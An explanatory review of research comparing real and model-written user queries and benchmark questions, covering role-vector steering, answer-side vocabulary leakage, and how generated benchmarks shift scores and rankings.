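*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real users with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model playing users on writing tasks. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the assistant version differed from real users by 0.609, and the base version, which has no assistant training, differed by 0.557. Two groups of real users differed by 0.020, so using the base model closed less than a tenth of the gap.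 Mehri and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that assistant training accounts for a small part of the gap for that pair.

### A "user" direction inside the model

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the habit in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They worked mainly with Qwen 3.5 9B, an assistant-trained model, and found a direction for the user role in four steps.

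1. They sampled 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 types, such as programming or creative ideas.
2. The model wrote reflections on each conversation, some from the user's point of view and some from the assistant's, using three phrasings of the instruction. Both kinds dealt with the same content, so differences of topic should largely cancel out.
3. Another model, GPT 5 Mini, threw out reflections that didn't represent the assigned role.
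4. The team recorded the activations at the first token of each remaining reflection, subtracted the assistant's from the user's, and averaged the differences.

The average, v, is the role vector. To steer the model, they added it to each activation h as the model processed the prompt and wrote:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. With α = 0.3, the push is 30% as long as the activation. A negative α pushes towards the assistant role.

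The model then wrote a request for each of 100 task goals, with no instruction to behave like a user. GPT 5 Mini scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and information pacing. A high pacing score means that a message doesn't give every detail at once. These are the scores for steering at layer 11.

| Steering | Brevity | Informality | Pacing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards user, 0.3 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
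| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards assistant, 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote 35 words that mentioned the manual, the parts and the tools. It had no source document and wasn't asked for an exam question, so neither is needed to produce a long, formal result. Steering it towards the assistant produced 83 words. Steering it towards the user produced 18, which were still more polite than most searches and began "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture".

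The effect on brevity looks well supported. Thirty people rated 200 requests, and their mean score rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at full strength. The effect on informality is less certain, because the judge model's score was 3.66 in the main experiment but 1.50 for the sample that people rated, at the same layer and strength. In repeat runs, the overall mean was also closer to 3.4 than 3.76. The choice of layer matters too, since layers 11 to 13 responded strongly but the average over all layers at full strength was only 2.01.

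Part of the gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the strongly steered model was largely repeating its instructions. About 30% of a request's words matched the task goal in order at α = 0.1, and about 63% did at 0.3. Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also became more user-like, but at 0.3 they sometimes produced repeated words and meaningless text. In simulated maths tutoring, steering raised similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, but it also raised the share of messages expressing doubt to 57.2%, compared with 33.7% for real students.

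The study shows that this model represents the two roles differently, and that steering it along that difference changes how much it writes. Without steering, it scores much closer to the assistant end than to the user end. But Jeong and colleagues did not compare the model with a base model, so they can't show that assistant training created the habit. The unsteered score also depends on the input. It was 1.47 when the model worked from detailed booking goals and 2.55 when it worked from short health queries with some background.

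### The most typical question, again and again

A team building a benchmark usually sends a model the same prompt hundreds of times, changing only the document. If the model returns the most typical question each time, the questions will all be alike.

Preference training can make a model favour typical responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes one mechanism: annotators tend to prefer the answer that a base model finds more likely, even when both answers are equally correct. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) identifies another in the training objective, which includes a penalty for straying from the original model. It proves that, where groups of people disagree, a model can produce the majority's choice far more often than the size of the majority warrants. In the simplest case, two responses start out equally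 likely and a share p of people prefer the first. With a penalty of weight β, the trained model gives the first response with probability

p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

Of the people asked, 54.4% chose the answer with jargon. At β = 0.1, a common setting, that preference becomes a probability of about 85%, so a slight preference could in principle turn into a strong tendency. Real training is messier, and the calculation assumes that the answers differ only in their jargon.

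The largest measurement of such repetition is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave models 100 open-ended prompts from real users and collected 50 responses to each from every model, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors fell into two clusters, and the larger cluster compared time to a river. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

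If this similarity between models carries over to questions, mixing several generating models may add less variety than a team hopes. But responses to one prompt share a topic, which makes them more similar whoever writes them, and Jiang and colleagues had no matching set of human responses. They also say it is unclear why different models respond similarly.

Evidence fairly consistently, though not unanimously, links training to a loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced the loss to preference training and found that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) preserved variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer instruction-tuned models than in older base models, but this comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of age. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion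 in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than their target, depending on the dataset.

Filice and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on test questions themselves, using DataMorgana, a tool that varies the instructions about question type and user type between requests. With both kinds of instruction, 37.2% of the questions about coronavirus articles shared a run of four words with another question. The figure rose to 40.1% without the instructions about users and to 90.8% without those about question types, almost the same as for a fixed prompt. The repetition therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and the model can write in other ways when told to.

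Typicality explains why questions resemble one another, but not why they are long. A model that always returned the most typical question would write short ones if those were typical for it, so one of the other causes must explain the length.

### No typing and nothing to find out

Naous and colleagues state, without testing it, that users often provide minimal input because typing takes effort. This is reasonable, since someone searching for a car can type two words, look at the results and add a third if necessary, while a model can write a 20-word query as easily as a short one. But the annotators in the car study also had to type, and they wrote two to three times as much as live shoppers. The effort of typing probably shortens questions mainly when the writer has no reason to write more. Comparing typed and spoken questions to the same assistant would help, since typing can't be the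 main reason if people speak just as briefly.

Another reason is that people who don't know an answer often don't know the words for it either. People also adjust how much they put into a sentence to what they expect the other side to understand. Someone using a search box, for example, expects fragments to be enough. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) argues that language models can't assess what the other side will understand.

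A team could test whether models write long, technical questions because they know the answer by showing a model only a document's title, much as Clark and colleagues did with their human writers. If its questions were still long and technical, knowing the answer could not be the main cause. The car study already comes close to such a test for length. Its models received only search conditions, which contained no answer, and still wrote far longer queries than live shoppers.

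## How much of the technical vocabulary comes from knowing the answer?

A model can know an answer from a document in its prompt or from its training, and removing the document eliminates only the first source. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, by Chenglong Ma and colleagues at RMIT University, comes closest to separating the two. The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when thinking about someone who knows less. The team had eight models write search queries, in most cases without showing them any documents, and traced where the terms in those queries came from.

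### The information-access boundary

In one search task, a friend is worried about their health after a trip to the UK during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person who knows only that might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

A page from the CDC, the US public-health agency, answers the friend's question. It explains that a prion is an infectious protein, that prions cause variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and that this illness differs from the "classic" form. A searcher would normally learn these terms from such a page, but the model's query already contains them.

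Ma and colleagues say that such a query crosses the information-access boundary, which separates what people have before their first search (their situation and what they already know) from what they could learn only from the results. An unusual word is not enough to show that a query crosses this boundary. Fewer than 2% of the people who wrote queries for the mad cow task used the word "affect", but anyone could have thought of it. The usual measures of overlap and variety can't distinguish "affect" from "prion", since both are rare in human queries.

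To distinguish them, the team needed many human queries for the same task, from people who had not seen an answer. They used the collection described in *UQV100* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2016), which has 100 tasks, each with a short backstory. Crowdworkers read a backstory and typed the first query they would use. The backstories use pronouns to avoid suggesting an obvious query. One describes someone who dreams of a fishing holiday in Maryland, thinks they may need a license, and wants to know how to "get one". The most popular query for it was "maryland fishing license", which came up 14 times. The 263 workers wrote 10,835 queries, or about 108 per task, all commissioned for the collection rather than taken from real searches.

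### Sorting the concepts in a query

The team split every query into concepts (words or short phrases) and assigned each concept to the first zone in this table that fitted.

| Zone | Rule |
|---|---|
| Backstory | The backstory contains the concept or a close paraphrase |
| Human-central | At least 10% of the workers on that task used it |
| Human-tail | At least one worker used it, but fewer than 10% did |
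| Generic | It is a stopword, a stock search term or a very common word |
| Answer-side | No worker used it, and it stands out in the relevant documents |
| Unassigned | None of the other rules applies |

A concept stands out if it appears in at least two relevant documents and ranks among their top 200 terms by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in these documents and rare elsewhere. The Hidden Concept Intrusion Rate (HCIR) of a query is then

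HCIR = answer-side concepts ÷ all non-generic concepts

Suppose the software splits the model's mad cow query into eight concepts: "NHS", "guidance", "prion", "disease", "symptoms", "classic", "variant" and "Creutzfeldt-Jakob". "Guidance" is generic, which leaves seven. If "prion", "variant" and "Creutzfeldt-Jakob" are answer-side, HCIR is 3/7, or 43%. Adding five ordinary words to the query would lower it to 3/12, or 25%, even though the query would still contain the same three answer-side concepts. The team therefore also reports the share of queries with at least one answer-side concept.

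The definition is partly circular. A concept counts as answer-side only if no worker used it, so the workers' own queries automatically score zero. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the study therefore can't show that models cross the boundary more often than people do, though it can compare prompts, models and tasks. Defining the zones with half of the workers and measuring the rate in the other half's queries could avoid this problem. The gap might be smaller than it looks, because a larger group of workers would probably have used some of the concepts that now count as answer-side.

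### How often the models crossed the boundary

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 families, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet line and DeepSeek. Each received five versions of the prompt. Three drew only on the backstory: a plain version, an expert version that told the model to write as a specialist, and a boundary version that told it to avoid unsupported concepts and gave an example. The other two deliberately gave away parts of the answer by adding either excerpts from relevant documents or the ten terms that stood out most in them. The team asked for 20 queries for each combination of task, model and prompt, and analysed 77,004 queries.

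Answer-side concepts made up 7.40% of all non-generic concepts and appeared in 97 of the 100 tasks. The three prompts without any document material averaged about 6.2%.

Document excerpts raised the rate surprisingly little, from 6.84% with the plain prompt to 8.02%. The list of terms raised it to 10.16%. So even when the models could read parts of relevant documents, they would probably have produced most of the answer-side concepts anyway. Comparing the plain prompt with the excerpts comes close to isolating the effect of the document. But it may understate that effect for ordinary benchmarks, because a benchmark prompt usually asks for a question that one particular document answers, which could make the model more likely to reuse that document's terms.

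The task mattered far more than the prompt or the model. Rates ranged from zero for some tasks to 17.2% for one. When the team averaged the queries for each combination of task, prompt and model, the task explained about 67% of the variance in those averages, and the prompt and the model less than 1% each. The task explained less of the variance among single queries, about 41%, because queries written under identical conditions also differ. This pattern is consistent with models drawing on what they know about a subject, since prion diseases have a much larger specialist vocabulary than fishing licenses.

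Telling the model to write as an expert lengthened its queries from an average of 12.2 tokens (roughly, words) to 17.9 and raised the share with at least one answer-side concept from 33.5% to 41.5%. But HCIR fell from 6.84% to 5.60%, because the extra words diluted it. The boundary instruction, which explicitly asked the model to avoid answer-side concepts, reduced the share of queries containing them to 20.7%. HCIR under this instruction was 6.28%, only slightly below the plain prompt's 6.84%, probably because the queries were shorter and each answer-side concept therefore counted for more.

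More capable models were no better at keeping answer-side concepts out of their queries. GPT-5.4 used at least one in 37.4% of its queries, compared with 28.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more on what they know. That doesn't explain why GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, had the highest rate, at 38.4%.

### Would a searcher really not know these words?

The software only checks whether a concept is prominent in the documents but missing from the backstory and the workers' queries. This doesn't show what people know, so the team had three people review 220 of the concepts labelled answer-side and decide where an ordinary searcher could have got each one.

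| Where the searcher could have got it | Share of the 220 |
|---|---|
| Only from research | 45.5% |
| Personal experience | 22.7% |
| Common knowledge | 22.3% |
| The backstory | 9.5% |

By the strict standard, which accepts only concepts that require research, the software was right 45.5% of the time, below the 50% target the team had set in advance. The figure rises to 68.2% under the relaxed standard, which also accepts concepts from personal experience. The backstory cases are mostly matching errors. For example, the software labelled "fistula treatment" as answer-side, although the backstory contained both words separately.

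Ma and colleagues argue that the middle two groups are still a problem, because people could know these terms but would more plausibly come across them while browsing than type them into a first query. This is reasonable, but it concerns what people type rather than what they know, and the only evidence for it is that none of roughly a hundred workers used the term. The strict figure is the better guide to how much of the vocabulary comes from knowing the answer. If we apply it to the 6.2% rate for prompts without document material, about 3 in every 100 non-generic concepts are things a searcher would have to look up. This estimate is rough because the 220 were not a simple random sample.

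The estimate also depends on how prominent a concept has to be in the documents. Counting only the top ten terms instead of the top 200 reduces the rate from 6.2% to 1.9%. But the software misses answer-side concepts that are prominent only in relevant documents nobody has judged. The rate is also a share of all non-generic concepts, including ordinary ones, so it must be higher among technical terms alone. In the cases the annotators confirmed, 73.7% of the concepts were names, technical vocabulary or terms for how something works.

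Models were poor judges of what people know. The team gave six models the same annotation task, and each classed as common knowledge between 16% and 32% of the concepts that people had said would need research. The models agreed with one another much more than with the human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, reached 0.79 between models but only 0.21 to 0.37 between models and people. A model asked to remove questions that ordinary users couldn't have written will therefore probably miss many of them, and a second model is likely to make the same mistakes.

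Models are also poor at estimating how hard exam questions are for people. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, the correlation between estimated and real difficulty was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Combining the best 14 models raised it only to about 0.66.

A model may correctly judge what someone knows and still not act on that judgment. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play game characters who could not hear or understand something in the prompt. When asked directly, most of the 11 smaller open models correctly said what the character could perceive, but when playing the character they used the hidden content anyway, at rates 67 to 72 percentage points above chance. Five of six leading commercial models rarely did so, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude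 Opus 5.5, which are newer than any model Ma and colleagues tested. Current models may therefore follow a boundary instruction better than the 20.7% figure suggests.

But Zhang told the models exactly which facts were off limits, whereas a model writing a query has to work out for itself which terms an ordinary person wouldn't know. Zhang also found that the leak stops if the prompt contains only what the character can observe, but that doesn't remove facts that a model learned in training.

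### What happens to the scores

The team ran all the queries through BM25, a standard keyword search method. "Judged" is the share of the first ten results that somebody had already rated for relevance.

| Who wrote the queries | HCIR | Judged | nDCG@10 | bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0 by definition | 91% | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Models, boundary prompt | 6.28% | 74% | 0.180 | 0.192 |
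| Models, plain prompt | 6.84% | 59% | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Models, expert prompt | 5.60% | 47% | 0.140 | 0.214 |
| Models, document excerpts | 8.02% | 57% | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| Models, list of terms | 10.16% | 59% | 0.182 | 0.244 |

The model-written queries score worse than the workers' queries on nDCG@10 but better on bpref. This is because nDCG@10 treats an unrated page as irrelevant, and the models' queries led to many pages that nobody had rated. Bailey and colleagues had people rate the top ten results of a BM25 search for each of the workers' queries, plus some further documents. The 91% for the workers' queries is therefore largely a result of how the documents were chosen for rating.

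*Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) introduced bpref for collections with missing ratings. It ignores unrated documents and measures how often a search ranks rated relevant documents above rated irrelevant ones. *bpref bug* (Buckley, 2005) gives an example with six relevant and four irrelevant documents. A search returns one irrelevant document first, followed by four relevant ones. Each of those four ranks above three of the four irrelevant documents and scores 3/4. The two relevant documents that the search missed score 0. The average over the six is 0.5, and adding unrated documents between these results would not change it.

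Ma and colleagues conclude that nDCG@10 underestimates the models' queries, which in their view find relevant pages that nobody has rated. That is probably part of the explanation, but bpref is biased in favour of the models' queries. Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by removing ratings at random, whereas the ratings here are missing systematically. The rated irrelevant pages are mostly ones that the workers' queries brought up by mistake, so bpref penalises the workers' queries for them. When a model's query brings up a different irrelevant page, that page is usually unrated and bpref ignores it. The models' advantage in bpref also disappeared when the team had a neural model re-rank the BM25 results. The workers' queries then scored 0.209 and the models' between 0.140 and 0.187. Only new ratings of the pages that the models' queries found could show which set of queries works better.

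Length does not explain why the models' queries led to so many unrated pages. When the team compared human and model-written queries of the same length, the gap remained. An earlier study on the same tasks supports this. Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, gave GPT-3.5 a backstory, a typical query length and a set of real examples. Its queries averaged 4.7 to 6.0 words, close to the workers' 5.3, yet 31% to 37% of the pages in their pooled top ten results were unrated, compared with 13% for the workers. (Without examples, the model wrote long queries that read like full questions.)

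Answer-side concepts explain very little of the shift either. The prompt that produced a query accounts for 0.9% of the variance in nDCG@10, and adding the query's HCIR raises this to 2.1%. This fits the table, where the expert prompt has the lowest HCIR of the five and also the fewest rated results. Most of the difference seems to come from wording in general. Models choose different ordinary words than people do, so a keyword search returns different pages.

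Within a single query, though, answer-side concepts affect the score a good deal. When the team deleted them from 14,755 queries, the average nDCG@10 fell by 0.066, more than when they deleted the same number of other content words. Queries with one such concept fell from 0.165 to 0.117, and queries with two or more fell from 0.208 to 0.116. Terms that the searcher may not have known were therefore making the search look considerably better on these queries. The effect hardly shows in the overall averages because only about a third of the queries written from the backstory alone contain such a concept. When the team instead inserted an answer-side concept into 289 queries that had none, nDCG@10 also fell slightly, and the share of rated results dropped from 66% to 58%.

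### Choosing queries after the model has written them

Since no prompt kept answer-side concepts out, the team took the 455 to 770 queries that the models had written for each task from the backstory alone and picked the one with the fewest such concepts. In 99 of the 100 tasks, the chosen query had none, and average HCIR was 0.06%, compared with 6.23% for a random choice. Five candidates per task were enough to find a clean query for 95% of the tasks. For the remaining task, the team had the models write new queries with a list of concepts to avoid, which produced clean ones.

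This was not a hard test, because about two thirds of the candidates already had no answer-side concepts. The team also judged success by the same labels it used for selection. A different way of splitting queries into concepts gave nearly identical results, which is some reassurance, but both methods use the same rule for what stands out in a document.

The selected queries were somewhat less useful for search than randomly chosen ones, with an nDCG@10 of 0.157 compared with 0.176. The score rose to 0.174 when the team selected only from queries with at least a typical share of the concepts that many workers had used. This rule also brought the queries' vocabulary closer to the workers', although Ma and colleagues caution that selected queries don't reproduce the natural range of human ones.

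The method is hard to use in practice because the software can label a concept answer-side only if it has dozens of independent human queries for the same task to check against. Ma and colleagues know of no other public collection with as many queries per task as UQV100. A company that hasn't launched its assistant yet has no such queries, and if it paid people to write that many, it could use them directly as the test.

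## Do such questions change scores and rankings?

To test whether wording alone changes scores, some researchers have rewritten existing questions in several styles while keeping their content the same. Others have compared whole benchmarks, which differ in both wording and content.

### The same question in different words

In the largest rewriting experiment, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, 2025) invented 1,200 writers by adding details such as age or level of education to 100 short character descriptions. A language model then rewrote the items of three benchmarks as each writer might have phrased them, with instructions to keep all the information and add none. The benchmarks were CoQA (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (multiple-choice questions on common sense) and DS-1000 (programming problems). A model also removed any rewrite from which the right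 answer no longer followed. Ten open models answered the rest.

Scores differed by 20 on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000 between the best and the worst quarter of the invented writers. Truong and colleagues call these differences percentage points, but their example suggests that they are relative changes. In that example, Qwen 3 32B's scores fell from 0.14 to 0.12, from 0.78 to 0.73 and from 0.18 to 0.12, which are losses of 2, 5 and 6 percentage points, or 14%, 6% and 33% of the higher score.

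The writers with the best scores used academic and technical language, with many nouns and complex sentences. Those with the worst scores wrote simpler sentences at a middle-school reading level and hedged more. Fourteen writers were in the bottom quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models, and nine of those were described as "less than high school-educated". The high-scoring style is therefore close to how models write questions by default, so a benchmark in that style would tend to inflate the scores of the systems it tests.

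However, the invented writers reflect a model's idea of how less educated or older people write, which may be very different from how they actually write. The model also rewrote the passage or problem description along with the question, which may have distorted the scores on CoQA. CoQA's scorer compared each answer with a reference in the original wording, so a correct answer taken from a reworded passage could lose marks. The other two benchmarks don't have this problem because they count correct answers.

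*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, a 2026 study of four small and mid-sized commercial models, found much smaller effects on accuracy. The team rewrote questions from HotpotQA, ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school maths) at four reading levels, from about fifth grade to college, and added typos and confused words at several rates. Accuracy differed by at most about 3 percentage points between reading levels and was highest at the middle levels. On GSM8K, three of the four models peaked at grades 7 to 9, and on ARC-Challenge all four peaked at grades 10 to 12. HotpotQA showed no consistent pattern. Typos lowered accuracy only on GSM8K, by about 0.6 points when they affected one word in five.

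These figures may understate the effect. The models already answered more than 90% of the ARC-Challenge and GSM8K questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, and the team could get four clean versions of only 13% to 18% of the items it tried.

The same study also tested advice, which has no single right answer. Ten invented applicants asked which graduate schools suited them, in prompts that varied in style but gave the same facts. Replies to the most formal prompts named about 0.8 more schools than replies to the simplest, but the formal prompts were also longer, at about 162 words compared with 115. After adjustment for length, replies to the most formal prompts named 1.3 fewer schools, and a judge model rated their advice 0.43 points less specific on a five-point scale. Since model-written questions are usually longer and more formal than real ones, the unadjusted result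 may be the better guide to what happens in a benchmark. Typos made the replies shorter and warmer but didn't change the number of schools named.

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested how dialect affects search. Software added features of African American Language to 4,999 health questions that people had posted online, producing three versions of each. Six retrievers then searched 112,165 replies for the doctor's reply to each question. A retriever scored 1 if the right reply came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. All six scored lower on the reworded questions. Some of the rewrites are clumsy ("how might can that renal functions be monitored"), so they may exaggerate the problem. But the retrievers also did worse on 647 real questions that contained features of the dialect than on a similar number in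 mainstream English. Those two sets of questions differed in content, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

Wording alone can therefore change scores, and in both the persona and the dialect experiments scores are higher for standard written English. The size of the effect is much less certain, ranging from almost nothing on school maths to a third of the score on programming problems. These experiments also leave out what may be the largest difference between real and model-written questions, which is that real users can leave most of what they want unsaid, as when someone types "BMW 330i". A rewrite that must preserve all the information can't reproduce that.

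### Longer questions that were easier to answer

To compare whole benchmarks, Majurski and Matuszek sampled 100 passages with human-written questions from each of 12 datasets and had 13 models write new questions about the same passages. Language models then answered both sets of questions without seeing the passages, either by choosing from four options or in their own words.

The researchers report two measures of agreement between the human-written and model-written sets. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) compares the order of the systems on the two sets, by average score over all the datasets. The accuracy correlation (Pearson's r) treats each system on each dataset as a separate point and is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. Because the datasets are not averaged, it also falls when one dataset becomes easier relative to the others. Neither measure changes if every score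 rises by the same amount.

| Who wrote the questions | Rank, multiple choice | Accuracy, multiple choice | Rank, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models mixed | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Scores depend heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote some of the longest questions, and the systems under test answered nearly all of them correctly. Across the generating models, the longer a model's questions were, the more the scores on them exceeded the scores on the human questions, though the trend was rough. Answer options showed no such trend.

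Majurski and Matuszek suggest that extra detail helps the system under test by putting it in the right "state of mind", or by giving it more to match against text from its training. One of their examples points to a simpler explanation, which is that the question rules out some of the wrong options. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a 37-token question about how the overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock, contributes to bacterial resistance. Two of the wrong options, that access to antibiotics prevents resistance and that their use in livestock has no significant effect, contradict the question itself. Llama 4 Maverick wrote a 22-token question on the same topic with four options that each name a possible mechanism, so the reader has to know which one is right. Poor wrong options can't be the whole explanation, though, because long questions were also easier without options.

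The trend is only a correlation. Models that write longer questions probably differ in other ways too, and the researchers didn't shorten the questions and retest them. The prompt also required disambiguating detail and difficulty, so the questions may differ from those that models write without such guidance. Many were still easier than the human-written ones.

A model rewrote the human questions to stand alone and made up most of their wrong options. The rewriting probably made the questions more like the generated ones, which would narrow the gap. The choice of rewriting model made little difference. When the researchers repeated the comparison on about half the datasets with two other rewriting models, the multiple-choice rank correlation for the mixed set stayed between 0.94 and 0.98.

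### Easier questions that were not easier because of their length

Most systems scored higher on model-written queries than on real ones in the search evaluation that Rahmani and colleagues analysed. To find out why, the team fitted a mixed model to 5,740 scores from 82 queries, 35 search systems and two judges (people and GPT-4). This type of regression estimates the effects of several features at once and gives each search system its own baseline, so it can estimate how much better systems do on a query from GPT-4 than on another query of the same length.

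With human judges, a query from GPT-4 raised nDCG by 0.059, while each additional word lowered it by 0.004. Length can't explain why GPT-4's queries scored higher in this case, so the advantage must come from their content or wording.

The standard error of 0.013 understates the uncertainty in the estimate of 0.059. Each query appears 70 times in the data, but the statistical model has no separate baseline for each query. Only 18 queries came from GPT-4, so a few unusually easy ones could produce the result. The comparison group also mixes real queries with queries from T5. Other studies of search found effects in both directions. Chroma, a company that makes a search database, found that unguided model-written queries inflate scores. In Ma and colleagues' study, model-written queries had a lower nDCG@10 than crowdworkers' queries, partly because some ratings were missing.

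Gill and colleagues provide stronger evidence that model-written questions can be easier without being longer. They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate both CondaQA and DROP, a reading test that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic with facts from a passage. Sixteen language researchers, who didn't know which version was which, judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones. On DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The team then kept only the generated items that one team member considered valid and on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score for how much the system's answer overlaps with the reference answer.

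| System under test | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier for every system, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. Extra length doesn't explain the gap on CondaQA, where the human questions were about nine words longer. Gill and colleagues think that the generated questions may follow patterns that models can exploit, or lack the creativity of the human ones, and they acknowledge that their detailed prompts may be partly responsible. DROP's human questions were also harder because the original crowdworkers had to write questions that an older AI system couldn't answer, and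 the team did not impose that condition on GPT-4 Turbo.

### A harder benchmark with the same ranking

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) had several models write multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia pages to recreate seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions. Eight models scored lower on average on the new questions than on the originals, but the order of their average scores was the same (a rho of 1.00).

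The results by subject, averaged here over the eight models, are much less uniform.

| Subject | Original MMLU | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4 | 47.7 |
| World religions | 81.1 | 52.7 |
| Astronomy | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| International law | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Nutrition | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Virology | 51.4 | 57.8 |
| Anatomy | 65.6 | 73.2 |

Almost all of the extra difficulty comes from social science and world religions. In the other five subjects, the model-written questions were about one point easier on average. The scores in the two hard subjects also look odd. In social science, the best model answered 91% of the original questions correctly but only 52% of the new ones, while a much weaker model, Qwen 1 7B, scored 46% on the new ones. Strong models should score well above weak ones on questions that are difficult but sound. When they all score about half, ambiguous questions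 or wrong answer keys are a likely cause. Annotators who checked 2,000 questions that the framework had generated from other documents found about 15% invalid. The original virology questions show a similar pattern, with every model scoring between 42% and 56%, so the new virology set may look easier only because the old one was flawed.

Shashidhar and colleagues also report a much weaker rank correlation, 0.30, across all 56 combinations of a subject and a model. Within each of the seven subjects, however, the rank correlation between the two versions, calculated from their results, lies between 0.81 and 0.98. The overall figure is low because the order of the subjects changed, with social science going from the easiest to the hardest. The new benchmark could therefore show which model was better, but not which subjects a model was good at.

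### Why the directions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the human-written questions. DROP's crowdworkers had to write questions that an AI system couldn't answer, and CondaQA's had to ask about the implications of a negation, so both groups deliberately wrote hard questions. A model that follows similar instructions but writes slightly less ambitious questions will produce an easier test. MMLU's questions come from exams that the better models already pass comfortably in most subjects, so a generated replacement can more easily be harder.

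Real user questions can be hard because they are vague. Van Elburg and colleagues compared human and model-written questions for RAG systems on four document collections, and the systems consistently did better on the model-written ones. One human question was "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", which has different answers for 1936 and 2016. A model-written question on the same collection was about the award Ethan Peck won at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival. It has only one possible answer, and the right passage is easy to find because the question names the person, the year and the event. Van Elburg and colleagues add that the generated questions may share more words with the documents.

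Detail therefore tends to help when it narrows the answer or leads the search to the right passage. It helps much less when it only adds another condition to reason about, as in many of the long CondaQA questions. This would explain why longer questions can be easier in Majurski and Matuszek's study and slightly harder in Rahmani and colleagues' regression, although neither study tested this explanation.

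Errors in the generated questions lower scores. In a separate test, Majurski and Matuszek had a model write questions from textbooks in six subjects and checked 120 of the questions by hand. Nine were faulty, usually because the question left out something the reader needed or the answer was wrong. Even a system that knows the subject perfectly would lose marks on such questions. The effects of helpful detail and faulty answer keys can cancel out, so a generated benchmark with about the same average score as a human-written one isn't necessarily a good substitute for it.

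The scoring method can also add bias. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4 graded the relevance of search results an average of 0.28 points higher than people did. If a model writes the queries and also grades the results, both steps may inflate the scores.

### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

The evidence supports using model-written benchmarks to rank systems that differ a lot, but not to rank close competitors. This limits a common defence of these benchmarks, which is that inflated scores do little harm because teams mostly want to know which system is better.

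A ranking changes only when a lower-scoring system gains more than a higher-scoring one by more than the original gap between them. In Gill and colleagues' test on DROP, the systems gained between 17 and 24 points, so their gains differed by up to about 7 points, while the original scores were spread over 24. All five systems kept their places. In their test on CondaQA, the gains ranged from 0.4 points for Llama to 14.3 for GPT-4o, but the original scores were spread over only 11, and GPT-4o went from last place to first. Kendall's tau between the two CondaQA rankings is −0.2, compared with 1 for DROP.

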